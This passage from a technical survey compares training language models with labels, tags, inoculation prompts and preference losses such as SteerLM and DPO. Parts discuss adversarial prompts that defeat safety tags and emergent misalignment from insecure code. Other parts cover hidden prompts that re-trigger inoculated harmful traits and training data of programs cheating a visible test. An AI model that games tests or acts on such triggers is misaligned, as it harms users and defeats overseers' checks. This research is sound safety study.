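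The label is only one part of the model's input, and the rest of the text can outweigh it. In the test, the good token came before the list of addresses, a combination that would have occurred rarely, if ever, in training. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains in general terms how this can happen. An ordinary model has to infer what kind of document it is continuing from the text so far, so whoever writes that text can change the inference. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to make the model continue in that style.

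Castillo and colleagues therefore moved the labels out of the text. A separate part of the network reads a list of features, chosen from a vocabulary of 844, that the next passage should or shouldn't have. The part that generates the text can read this information but can't change it. They also joined unrelated passages during pretraining to make the earlier text a less reliable guide than the features.

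They report that their 3-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts much better than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open chat model of similar size, despite training on less than 5% as many tokens. The two models followed the requested features about equally well.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested using labels only during fine-tuning. They trained models with plain likelihood on the first 50% or 90% of the data, then used each of the five objectives for the rest. None of these models matched one trained with labels throughout. On personal information, the average score was .0013 with labels throughout, .0018 with labels for the last half and .0023 with labels for the last tenth. After ten rounds of adversarial prompts, the model trained with labels throughout scored only as high as a fine-tuned model did after one round.

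Their explanation is that a model which first learns bad behaviour must later unlearn it, and that large language models resist forgetting what they have learned. They also attribute the result to the amount of feedback. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the model given labels from the start was also trained on two to ten times as much labelled text.

The late start had another disadvantage, because adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary made the model worse at first. It took about 100 million tokens of training to recover, a third of the shorter fine-tuning run, which may explain part of the gap.

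Models with 124 million parameters can't hold a useful conversation, so the experiments measure what a model writes on its own more than how it responds to a user's request. As in Quark's toxicity test, the same programs labelled the training data and scored the output.

Korbak and colleagues didn't compare their methods with any pairwise method such as DPO. They tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the fine-tuning stage but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results. Their experiments therefore don't show whether early labels still help a model that later goes through preference training.

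### Harmfulness tags

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and followed pretraining with the usual instruction tuning, including examples of refusals. It used one control token to mark potentially unsafe content. A program inserted this token at random positions in every unsafe passage, in a quantity equal to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text.

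Since there is no good token to request, the generation method, Safe Beam Search, uses the tag as a warning. It extends ordinary beam search by checking, for every candidate continuation, how likely the model is to produce the tag next. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most probable continuations from the rest. For example, if four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, it discards the first two, even if they are the most fluent.

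The tag turns the language model into its own safety classifier, as Director's second output layer does, but without changing the architecture. One drawback is that the cut is relative, so the search keeps half of the candidates and discards the rest even when all of them are harmless or all are harmful.

After instruction tuning, models with and without the safety measures refused nearly all harmful requests. The difference appeared when Maini and colleagues trained the models further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model fulfils.

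| Pretraining | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The full method, with tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Better data thus accounts for more than half of the headline fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, and the tags and the search presumably account for the remaining drop from 20.0%. Training on only the safest text, a form of filtering, made the model more vulnerable, whereas filtering had been one of the strongest methods in Korbak and colleagues' tests. One possible reason for the difference is that the later test used harmful requests, and a model that has never read about harmful subjects has had little chance to learn when to refuse.

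Maini and colleagues also compared adding tags in pretraining with adding them only in instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time with early tags and about 30% with late ones. The researchers conclude that later training doesn't remove behaviour learned in pretraining. However, the model with late tags had ordinary pretraining, while the 8% figure matches the result for the full package, which also includes rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. If the model with early tags had the full package, the comparison overstates the benefit of early tags.

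Tags also have the same weakness as Quark's reward tokens once the weights are public. Anyone could get around the tags with an ordinary search that ignores them.

### Inoculation prompting

A model needs many examples to learn what a control token means, whereas an instruction in plain English already has a meaning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) use this to label bad behaviour during fine-tuning. They put a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait before the training examples that show it, fine-tune by ordinary likelihood, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

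One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated English questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. A second model was trained on the same answers, but with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to the Spanish examples. It never answered in Spanish and used French instead.

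Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model, which leaves less to learn. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.001. The loss is 6.9, and training changes the weights a lot. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.1, so training changes the weights less and is less likely to make Spanish the model's default.

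The instruction's wording has to match the trait. Insecure code is a common test case because models fine-tuned on it often become harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. An instruction that described the errors in the code prevented most of this, but a similar instruction that mentioned only writing code did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against speaking Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, an assistant who wrote in capital letters.

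Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on training data that mixed useful skills with bad habits. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming answers that all cheated by returning the value needed to pass one visible test. They tried four instructions that asked for such cheating, and with two of them the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It probably learned from the cheating examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

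Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction by testing how strongly it brings out the trait before any training. In four of five cases, this strength predicted how well the instruction would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, the Qwen model just described, no instruction produced any cheating before training, yet some still worked.

Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. In a test of excessive agreement with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often fail to bring out harmful traits, perhaps because the starting model refuses them. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than a more direct request.

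### When the trait comes back

Inoculation leaves the unwanted behaviour available under the right prompt, as the Bayes account of conditioning would predict. Other prompts can also bring it back, which is a bigger problem. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about writing code, which neither asked for harm nor appeared in training, could make an inoculated model harmful again.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure on three datasets. Inoculated models behaved well under standard tests but became harmful when the system prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was innocent or meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. This matters in practice because, as Dubiński and colleagues note, Anthropic has used inoculation in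 training its production models.

The same can happen without any labels. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, and the coding format unintentionally became a control token. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were harmful, but the share rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

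How much of the trait returns seems to depend on how close the prompt is to the training instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured this closeness in the network's internal activity just before it answers. This measure predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the wording alone.

Several newer methods try to narrow the range of prompts that trigger an unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared one of them with plain inoculation, using prompts that didn't ask for the trait. The newer method produced less of the trait in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. But the original instruction still triggered the trait. In a test where the trait was writing in capitals, answers under that instruction scored 90.6 out of 100 for capitals.

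Another approach replaces the English instruction with a new token whose meaning the model learns in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used such a token to mark a "quarantine" setting for bad behaviour. Every tested prompt that contained the token made the model more harmful. Prompts that negated the token or replaced it with English synonyms often did too, although the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

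*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports fewer harmful answers when users try to type the label themselves if the label is a learned token instead of English text. With an earlier method that used an English label, 12 to 32% of answers were harmful when a user typed it. With a learned token, at most 8% were, and in one test with a Qwen model the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%. The learned token was worse at preserving a harmless habit in another model, OLMo, which was supposed to keep adding historical background. OLMo did this in 15 to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% under the earlier method.

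## Chain of Hindsight and chat models trained on rated answers

In early 2023, before inoculation prompting, Hao Liu, Carmelo Sferrazza and Pieter Abbeel built a fine-tuning method called Chain of Hindsight. It replaces Quark's reward tokens with plain English labels such as "good" and "bad", and puts answers of different quality into the same training text.

### One training sequence

Suppose a person has read two answers to a question and preferred the second. Chain of Hindsight joins the question, both answers and the verdicts into one text:

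> Why is the sky blue? Bad: The sky is blue because it reflects the sea. Good: The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more than red light.

The model trains on the answers with the ordinary likelihood loss. The loss skips the feedback words "Bad" and "Good", which serve only as context, so the model doesn't learn to generate them. As in other forms of reward conditioning, it still learns to write the false answer after "Bad".

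Unlike in Quark, the model can condition on the bad answer while it learns to produce the good one. In principle, it can then learn what distinguishes them, which in this example is the explanation after "because".

Both answers begin with "The sky is blue because", so the model can also predict the start of the good answer by copying the bad one. If copying raises a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.95, the loss on that word falls from 1.6 to 0.05, and the model learns very little about how to produce it without copying. Liu and colleagues therefore randomly hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. This hides at most two tokens in a 40-token answer, but the model can't rely on any particular token being visible.

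At generation time, the software adds "Good" after the user's question and the model writes the answer. The prompt contains no bad answer to improve on, so the model must have learned what "Good" means without one, not just how to correct a draft.

Chain of Hindsight doesn't use a pairwise loss, a reward model or a reference model, but it still needs paired data because it builds its chains from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A developer who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on answers to different prompts couldn't build the sequence above.

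### What the raters preferred

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and models from Meta's open OPT family. They hired 75 people to compare these models' outputs with those of other methods. These were the results for summaries:

| Compared with | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Other method preferred | Share won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 45.3% | 30.8% | 60% |
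| Conditional SFT | 42.3% | 29.6% | 59% |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7% | 21.4% | 74% |

The comparison with conditional SFT is the most informative, because that method also trains on labelled good and bad answers but keeps them in separate texts. The advantage suggests that seeing both answers together helps. (The authors of KTO later tested conditional SFT too, against their own loss.)

Unlikelihood training performed worst, which is consistent with its other results on whole replies. The less-preferred summary of a post probably shares most of its important words with the better one, and the penalty applies to those words too.

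In dialogue, raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately and preferred Chain of Hindsight to SFT and RLHF on both. The method did worse than plain SFT in small models and better only in larger ones. A small model may not understand the feedback words well enough to use them, in which case it learns to imitate the bad answers along with the good ones.

Liu and colleagues tuned the competing methods themselves and added the RLHF baseline only in a revision of the paper. RLHF is sensitive to its settings, so Chain of Hindsight's win over one team's run is weak evidence that it would beat a well-tuned one.

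The automatic test for dialogue is also indirect. It measures how often a model picks out the preferred dialogue of a pair, without scoring anything the model writes. A model can rank two given replies correctly and still write one that is worse than both.

The comparison also omits DPO, the natural rival since both methods use preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* appeared in May 2023, after the first version of Chain of Hindsight but before its last major revision in October. No independent team seems to have repeated the human evaluations, so the evidence for using chains over separate labelled answers comes from one group's experiments.

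### SteerLM: several labels on one answer

Later methods for chat models went back to labelling answers individually. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from NVIDIA, replaced one overall verdict on each answer with separate ratings for attributes such as quality, helpfulness and humour, and trains the model in four steps.

1. People rate a set of answers on each attribute, and a network called the attribute prediction model learns to predict their ratings.
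2. This network labels a larger collection of existing answers.
3. A pretrained language model trains on the collection by likelihood, with the labels as part of the input. This is conditional SFT with more than one label.
4. Optionally, the new model writes answers of its own, the attribute model labels them, and the language model trains once more.

The last step resembles one round of Quark's loop, but most of the training uses off-policy answers from existing datasets.

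Because the attributes are separate, a user who wants a short, serious answer can request high helpfulness with low verbosity and no humour, while another asks the same model for a joke. Dong and colleagues object that RLHF fixes these choices during training, so users can't change them afterwards.

The follow-up *HelpSteer* (2023) simplified the labelling by using a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a small output layer for each attribute to predict its level as a number. A 70-billion-parameter model then trained on the labelled answers for 800 steps, about two passes through the data.

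Dong and colleagues report that people and automatic judges preferred SteerLM's answers to those of many models trained with RLHF. On the Vicuna benchmark, where an automatic judge scores answers to chat questions, NVIDIA reports 655.75 points for its 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model, compared with 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model trained with SFT alone, scored 646.25.

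*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) independently tested a version of SteerLM on dialogue and found that it moved far from the SFT model and reached a very high perplexity. That version had no trained attribute model and used ad hoc rules to turn GPT-3.5 ratings into labels, so the poor result may be due more to the labels than to SteerLM. Researchers still use the method as a baseline. In 2026, Castillo and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter SteerLM-style baseline on 361,018 conversations.

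### OpenChat: the source as the label

Even SteerLM needs people to rate some answers. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used no ratings and labelled each answer by its source. Its data were about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest.

The label is part of the conversation format. Training conversations from GPT-4 mark the speakers as "GPT4 User" and "GPT4 Assistant", and the others replace "GPT4" with "GPT3". After training, the software always uses the GPT-4 format.

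Wang and colleagues also gave each GPT-4 conversation a weight of 1 in the loss and each GPT-3.5 conversation a weight of 0.1. Since there were over ten times as many GPT-3.5 conversations, the two sources had about the same total weight.

They derive these weights from the RLHF objective, a reward minus a KL penalty. Their reference is the distribution of answers from each source, instead of the pretrained model. For a prompt x, an answer y and a source label c, the best policy is

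π*(y | x, c) ∝ π_c(y | x, c) × exp(r/β)

Here π_c is the distribution of the data under label c, r is the reward and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The reward depends only on the source, so under a given label exp(r/β) is the same for every answer and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The best policy under the GPT-4 label is therefore the distribution of GPT-4's answers, whatever the reward. The weights can matter only because one network has to fit both sources and can't fit either perfectly.

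The experiments are consistent with this reading. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B with and without each component and measured win rates against older OpenAI models, using language models as judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Labels only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
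| Plain SFT, all answers | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| Plain SFT, GPT-4 answers only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 64.5 |
| Plain SFT, GPT-3.5 answers only | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

Removing the labels lowered the score by 16.8 points, while removing the weights lowered it by only 3.3. MT-Bench and Vicuna have 80 questions each, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance, but the larger one almost certainly isn't.

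Filtering, which here means plain SFT on the GPT-4 answers, did much better than training on everything without labels but still fell well short of the labelled model. The size of that gap is uncertain because the three scores in the filtering row average 67.9, while the printed average is 64.5. A Vicuna score of 74.4 instead of the printed 84.4 would explain the discrepancy. Either way, most of the gap comes from MT-Bench. Its questions have a follow-up, and 6,000 conversations may be too few to learn from.

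When Wang and colleagues instead put the GPT-3.5 format before the test questions, the same model scored substantially lower. It had learned from the weaker answers without answering at their level by default.

A conversation's source is only a rough measure of its quality, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong answer from GPT-4 is labelled good, and a careful one from GPT-3.5 is labelled bad. The label can also reflect other differences between the sources, such as the kinds of questions people asked the more expensive model. To check that the GPT-4 conversations were better, the team had GPT-4 score 128 conversations from each source, and it scored its own higher. GPT-4 also judged the main benchmarks, which may favour a model that imitates GPT-4, though Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges.

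OpenChat averaged 77.3, close to the 74.4 of Llama-2-chat-13b, which Meta built from the same base model with SFT and RLHF on human preferences. But WizardLM 1.2, also built from that base, reached 74.3 with SFT alone, on different data. Differences in data can evidently produce gaps of about three points, and Wang and colleagues didn't run DPO on their own data.

### SteerLM against DPO and PPO

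The best comparison of attribute labels with preference methods is also from NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had people rate 21,362 answers, two per prompt, from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Good ratings of single answers were hard to collect. At first, agreement between raters on helpfulness was only 0.465, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.706 by using at least three raters per answer and removing unreliable ones, and in the end they excluded about half of the annotations. Although each score applies to a single answer, they had each rater score both answers to a prompt in succession, so that the comparison would help calibrate the scores.

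A rated answer's score has the same meaning for every prompt. Preference pairs train a reward model only to rank answers to the same prompt, and adding 10 to all the rewards for one prompt would leave every comparison unchanged. A reward of 4 on one prompt may therefore mean less than a reward of 2 on another. Conditioning needs labels that are comparable across prompts, because the software attaches the same top scores to every prompt.

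Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the scores and used it to fine-tune Llama 3 70B in several ways. In the table, MT-Bench is a grade out of 10, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true statements over false ones. The last two columns, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, measure wins on user-style prompts. AlpacaEval corrects for answer length, and Arena Hard consists largely of difficult coding problems.

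| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | .6025 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | .6321 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | .6328 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | .5629 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | .5919 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, one round | 8.24 | .5911 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | .5913 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

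SteerLM came first on MT-Bench, DPO on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, and PPO on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues suggest that SteerLM suits MT-Bench because the benchmark's prompts combine many requirements. They also consulted MT-Bench when choosing which saved version of a model to keep, which may have contributed to SteerLM's lead, though it probably inflated every method's score a little. On the other three tests, all the SteerLM models scored slightly below plain SFT.

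Many of the differences are too small to interpret. The AlpacaEval scores have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of more than two points either way. PPO's drop of .04 on TruthfulQA is more serious, and Wang and colleagues suspect it happened because the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions. SteerLM dropped by only .01, although its standard request includes the top mark for correctness.

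The methods didn't train on the same data either. The first DPO model used 7,221 pairs made directly from the human scores, excluding pairs with equal helpfulness scores. PPO used the prompts from HelpSteer2. SteerLM used about 100,000 conversations from another dataset, Daring Anteater, labeled by the reward model.

Iterative DPO and one round of SteerLM 2.0 offer the closest comparison. Both used ten sampled answers to each of about 20,000 prompts from Daring Anteater, scored by the same reward model. DPO trained on only the best and worst answer to each prompt, whereas SteerLM 2.0 trained on all ten. SteerLM 2.0 was ahead by 0.15 on MT-Bench and DPO by 0.042 on TruthfulQA. DPO also led by 3.7 points on Arena Hard, a gap near the limit of what chance could explain. Neither method was clearly better overall, even though SteerLM 2.0 needs no preference pairs.

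### How SteerLM 2.0 uses the worse answers

The original SteerLM trains on labelled answers and relies on the model to follow the labels. SteerLM 2.0 also corrects the model when its answers don't match the requested labels. It trains the model toward the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for exact conditioning on those labels, using the reward model to estimate the probability that each answer would receive them.

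Training starts by sampling several answers to a prompt that includes the requested marks, then computes the share of their combined probability that each answer should have. Suppose four answers have target shares of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Before the first update, each has a share of 0.25. The update pushes each answer's log-probability by its target share minus its current share, which gives +0.35, 0, −0.15 and −0.20.

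The two weakest answers thus lose probability directly, which never happens in ordinary conditional SFT. Unlike in gradient ascent, this push stops once the model's shares match the targets. The method needs a reward model that can score many samples. The benefit was modest, with two rounds raising the MT-Bench grade from 8.17 to 8.28.

### When labels help most

Wang and colleagues also trained models on Open Assistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations that vary widely in quality. Daring Anteater is more consistent because strong language models wrote most of it.

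| Dataset and training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant, SFT | 6.75 | .5137 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| Open Assistant, SteerLM | 7.44 | .5713 | 20.9 | 19.2 |
| Daring Anteater, SFT | 7.96 | .6025 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Daring Anteater, SteerLM | 8.17 | .5919 | 31.1 | 39.3 |

Labels improved every score on the mixed data and nearly doubled the Arena Hard score. On the uniform data, they improved only the MT-Bench score. This makes sense because a label carries little information when almost every answer gets the same one. OpenChat's large gain also came from a dataset with a few strong answers among many weaker ones.

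Better data still mattered more than labels. On Arena Hard, a model trained on Daring Anteater with plain SFT scored 39.6, while one trained on Open Assistant with SteerLM scored 19.2. Developers who can get uniformly good answers have less need for a method that learns from bad ones.

### Written feedback

Five numbers leave out much of what a reader might say about an answer. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* therefore introduced ALT, which for dialogue and summaries conditions the model on comments written by GPT-3.5. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* arranges such methods by how far they compress a comment, from keeping the full text to reducing it to a single number.

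The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues keeps the full text of the feedback. They hope that a model that understands language can combine comments. If one program in the training data was called "correct but slow" and another "fast but has a bug", the model might write a correct and fast one on request, even if no program in the training data was described that way. They compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having seen one.

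To test the method, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and, separately, on general reasoning questions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the feedback. It also gave each answer a numerical score, which served as the reward for GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three general ones.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
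| Starting model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Written feedback, fixed data | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Written feedback, with new samples | 38.7% | 47.8% |

On fixed data, written feedback did slightly worse than filtering. Nearly all of its gain in mathematics came from the second stage, which used new samples and comments. If the model gives a poor answer when conditioned on praise, that answer gets a critical comment, and training then associates it with the criticism instead of the praise. Quark depended on new samples in the same way.

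Training on written feedback matched GRPO's final scores, but this doesn't show that comments are better than numbers. Its lead in mathematics was only 0.3 points, and it was five points ahead on the 2024 AIME competition but almost six behind on the 2025 one. Changing the training settings made a bigger difference than changing the method. Written feedback reached only 35.3% with one update per batch of samples, compared with 38.7% with four updates from a larger batch. GRPO was also at a disadvantage because it had to rely on GPT-5-nano's scores, although mathematics answers can usually be checked exactly.

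Luo and colleagues describe their method as needing no verifier and no filtering, but they used both to build their fixed dataset. They sampled eight answers per problem, dropped the problems on which all eight were right or all were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. The loss treats these two answers separately, so the method doesn't need pairs in principle, but the experiment didn't include the kind of unbalanced feedback that users produce.

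The model had clearly learned to adjust its answers to the feedback in the prompt. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the version trained on fixed data solved 68.5% when the feedback was entirely positive and 17.1% when it was entirely negative. The starting model solved 63.8%, so learning to write bad answers on request hadn't prevented the trained model from writing good ones.

Comments that mixed praise with criticism could lower accuracy. With "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose with superfluous code" in the prompt, 74.3% of the answers contained code, as requested, but only 53.9% were correct, many fewer than under pure praise, even though the comment describes a correct answer. Perhaps superfluous code often accompanied mistakes in the training data, and the model learned that association as well as the meaning of the words. The results also don't test whether the model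 can combine comments, as hoped, because the positive feedback in the prompts came from comments that GPT-5-nano had already given to real answers.

Praise for brevity also made the model's answers progressively shorter. When the requested feedback mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, which received more comments about conciseness, and training on these examples shortened the answers further. The loss also became unstable, and both problems continued until Luo and colleagues removed all comments about length. A numerical reward can also favour short answers, but a comment explicitly names a trait that the model can exaggerate.

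Luo and colleagues also compared detailed comments in the style of a professional reviewer with casual remarks such as "That looks right to me". With casual remarks, average accuracy in mathematics was 32.8%, which was 2.5 points lower than with detailed comments but still well above the starting model's 27.0%. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds after examining the answer in the same way, so they differed in style and detail more than in accuracy. Real users, by contrast, often misjudge answers, as members of the public did when they labelled BlenderBot 3's replies.

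## Direct preference optimisation: what the pair and the reference model change

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the two answers of a preference pair in the loss, whereas Chain of Hindsight puts both answers in the training text and relies on the model to learn the difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 to pursue the goal of RLHF without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

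### The loss

For a prompt with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β × M), where M = log[p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)] − log[p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)]

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p_ref is the probability under the frozen reference model, and σ is the sigmoid function. The log-ratio margin M is the preferred answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model, minus the rejected answer's gain. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −90, and training has moved them to −95 and −110. The preferred answer has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 20, so M is 5 − (−20) = 25. With β at 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.08.

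The formula comes from the RLHF objective, in which β is the weight on the KL penalty. For a reward r, the best possible model has the same form as in OpenChat's derivation, now with the usual reference model:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x), the total that makes the probabilities sum to one, is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(p*/p_ref) + β log Z(x), so any language model implies a reward, up to the unknown term β log Z(x).

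Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices, which gives the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ as σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, which cancels in the subtraction but would remain if there were only a single labelled answer. DPO then maximises the likelihood of people's recorded choices, just as ordinary likelihood training maximises the likelihood of text.

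### What the gradient adds

Gradient descent on this loss moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(−βM) × [∇log p(y⁺) − ∇log p(y⁻)]

The part in brackets combines likelihood training on the good answer y⁺, which raises its probability, with gradient ascent on the loss for the bad answer y⁻, which lowers its probability. Compared with gradient ascent alone, DPO adds a good answer to the same prompt, a reference model and a weight, σ(−βM).

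The matched alternative helps most where the two answers begin to differ. Suppose the rejected answer is "You are a complete idiot" and the preferred one is "You are a kind person". The words "You are a" have the same context in both, so their gradients cancel exactly and the update does not penalise them. At the fourth word, the update raises the logit of "kind", lowers that of "complete" by the same amount and leaves all other logits unchanged. After that the contexts differ, and the preferred answer contains no alternative to "idiot" after "You are a complete", so the update on "idiot" is plain gradient ascent, scaled by β and the weight. A pair whose answers differ from the first word therefore benefits very little from the matched alternative.

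The weight shrinks as the pair separates. With β at its default of 0.1, it takes these values:

| Log-ratio margin M | Weight |
|---|---|
| −30 | 0.95 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

A margin of 30 is smaller than it looks, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If the rejected answer has 100 tokens and each becomes 26% less likely, the margin reaches 30 even if the preferred answer's probability stays the same. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.5, so the weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of only 6.

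The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they have no gradient and affect training only through the weight. They set the point from which DPO measures progress. If the reference model already prefers the good answer by 60, M still starts at zero and the weight at 0.5, so DPO penalises an answer the model would almost never have written. Pairwise CRINGE, which has no reference model, would skip that pair. If the reference model instead prefers the bad answer by 60, the weight falls to 0.05 by the time training has closed half of the gap, and the model may continue to rank the bad answer first.

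The reference model also constrains the trained model less in DPO than in RLHF, which computes its KL penalty on answers the model samples during training. DPO's loss includes only the two recorded answers, so it doesn't measure how much probability moves to a third answer.

### The "unlikelihood" baseline

*Direct Preference Optimization* compares DPO with a baseline that it calls unlikelihood, citing Welleck and colleagues, but the baseline uses a different loss from theirs. It maximises log p of the preferred answer and minimises log p of the rejected one, with a coefficient α between 0 and 1 on the second term. That term amounts to gradient ascent on the usual training loss for the rejected answer, so it has no lower bound, unlike Welleck and colleagues' penalty, −log(1 − p).

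Rafailov and colleagues reported scores for this baseline on only one task, in which GPT-2 large continued IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, giving six pairs per opening. The team tried four values of α from 0.05 to 1. DPO had the best trade-off between positive sentiment and KL divergence from the reference model, ahead of both this baseline and PPO.

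Rafailov and colleagues found that the baseline's summaries of Reddit posts were generally meaningless. One consisted of the word "girl" followed by "when" over and over. They blamed the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood and left the baseline out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

The DPO paper also warns that DPO without its weight can make a model degenerate, and it cites the same baseline samples as evidence. Without the weight, DPO is the same algorithm as the baseline with α at 1, because both have the gradient ∇log p(y⁺) − ∇log p(y⁻), up to a constant factor. The reference model disappears too, because it acted only through the weight. The paper therefore has only a few samples from one algorithm and no separate experiment on the weight. The samples are good evidence that an unbounded loss needs something to switch it off, but they don't show how the bounded unlikelihood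 loss would have performed.

DPO itself did well on those harder tasks. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. These tests measure which answers people like, not how often the model produces something it shouldn't, and the evidence on that is less favourable.

### Likelihood displacement

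Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start with a log-probability of −100. Training could move them to −85 and −115, or to −120 and −150. The margin is 30 and the loss is 0.05 in both cases, but in the second case the preferred answer has become almost 500 million times less likely, and the probability it lost has gone to other outputs.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the preference loss falls during training. Several teams had already observed this. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

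They produced it in a simple setting, where a model receives a statement and outputs one token to indicate agreement or disagreement. After SFT on the preferred tokens, the team trained the model with DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
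|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
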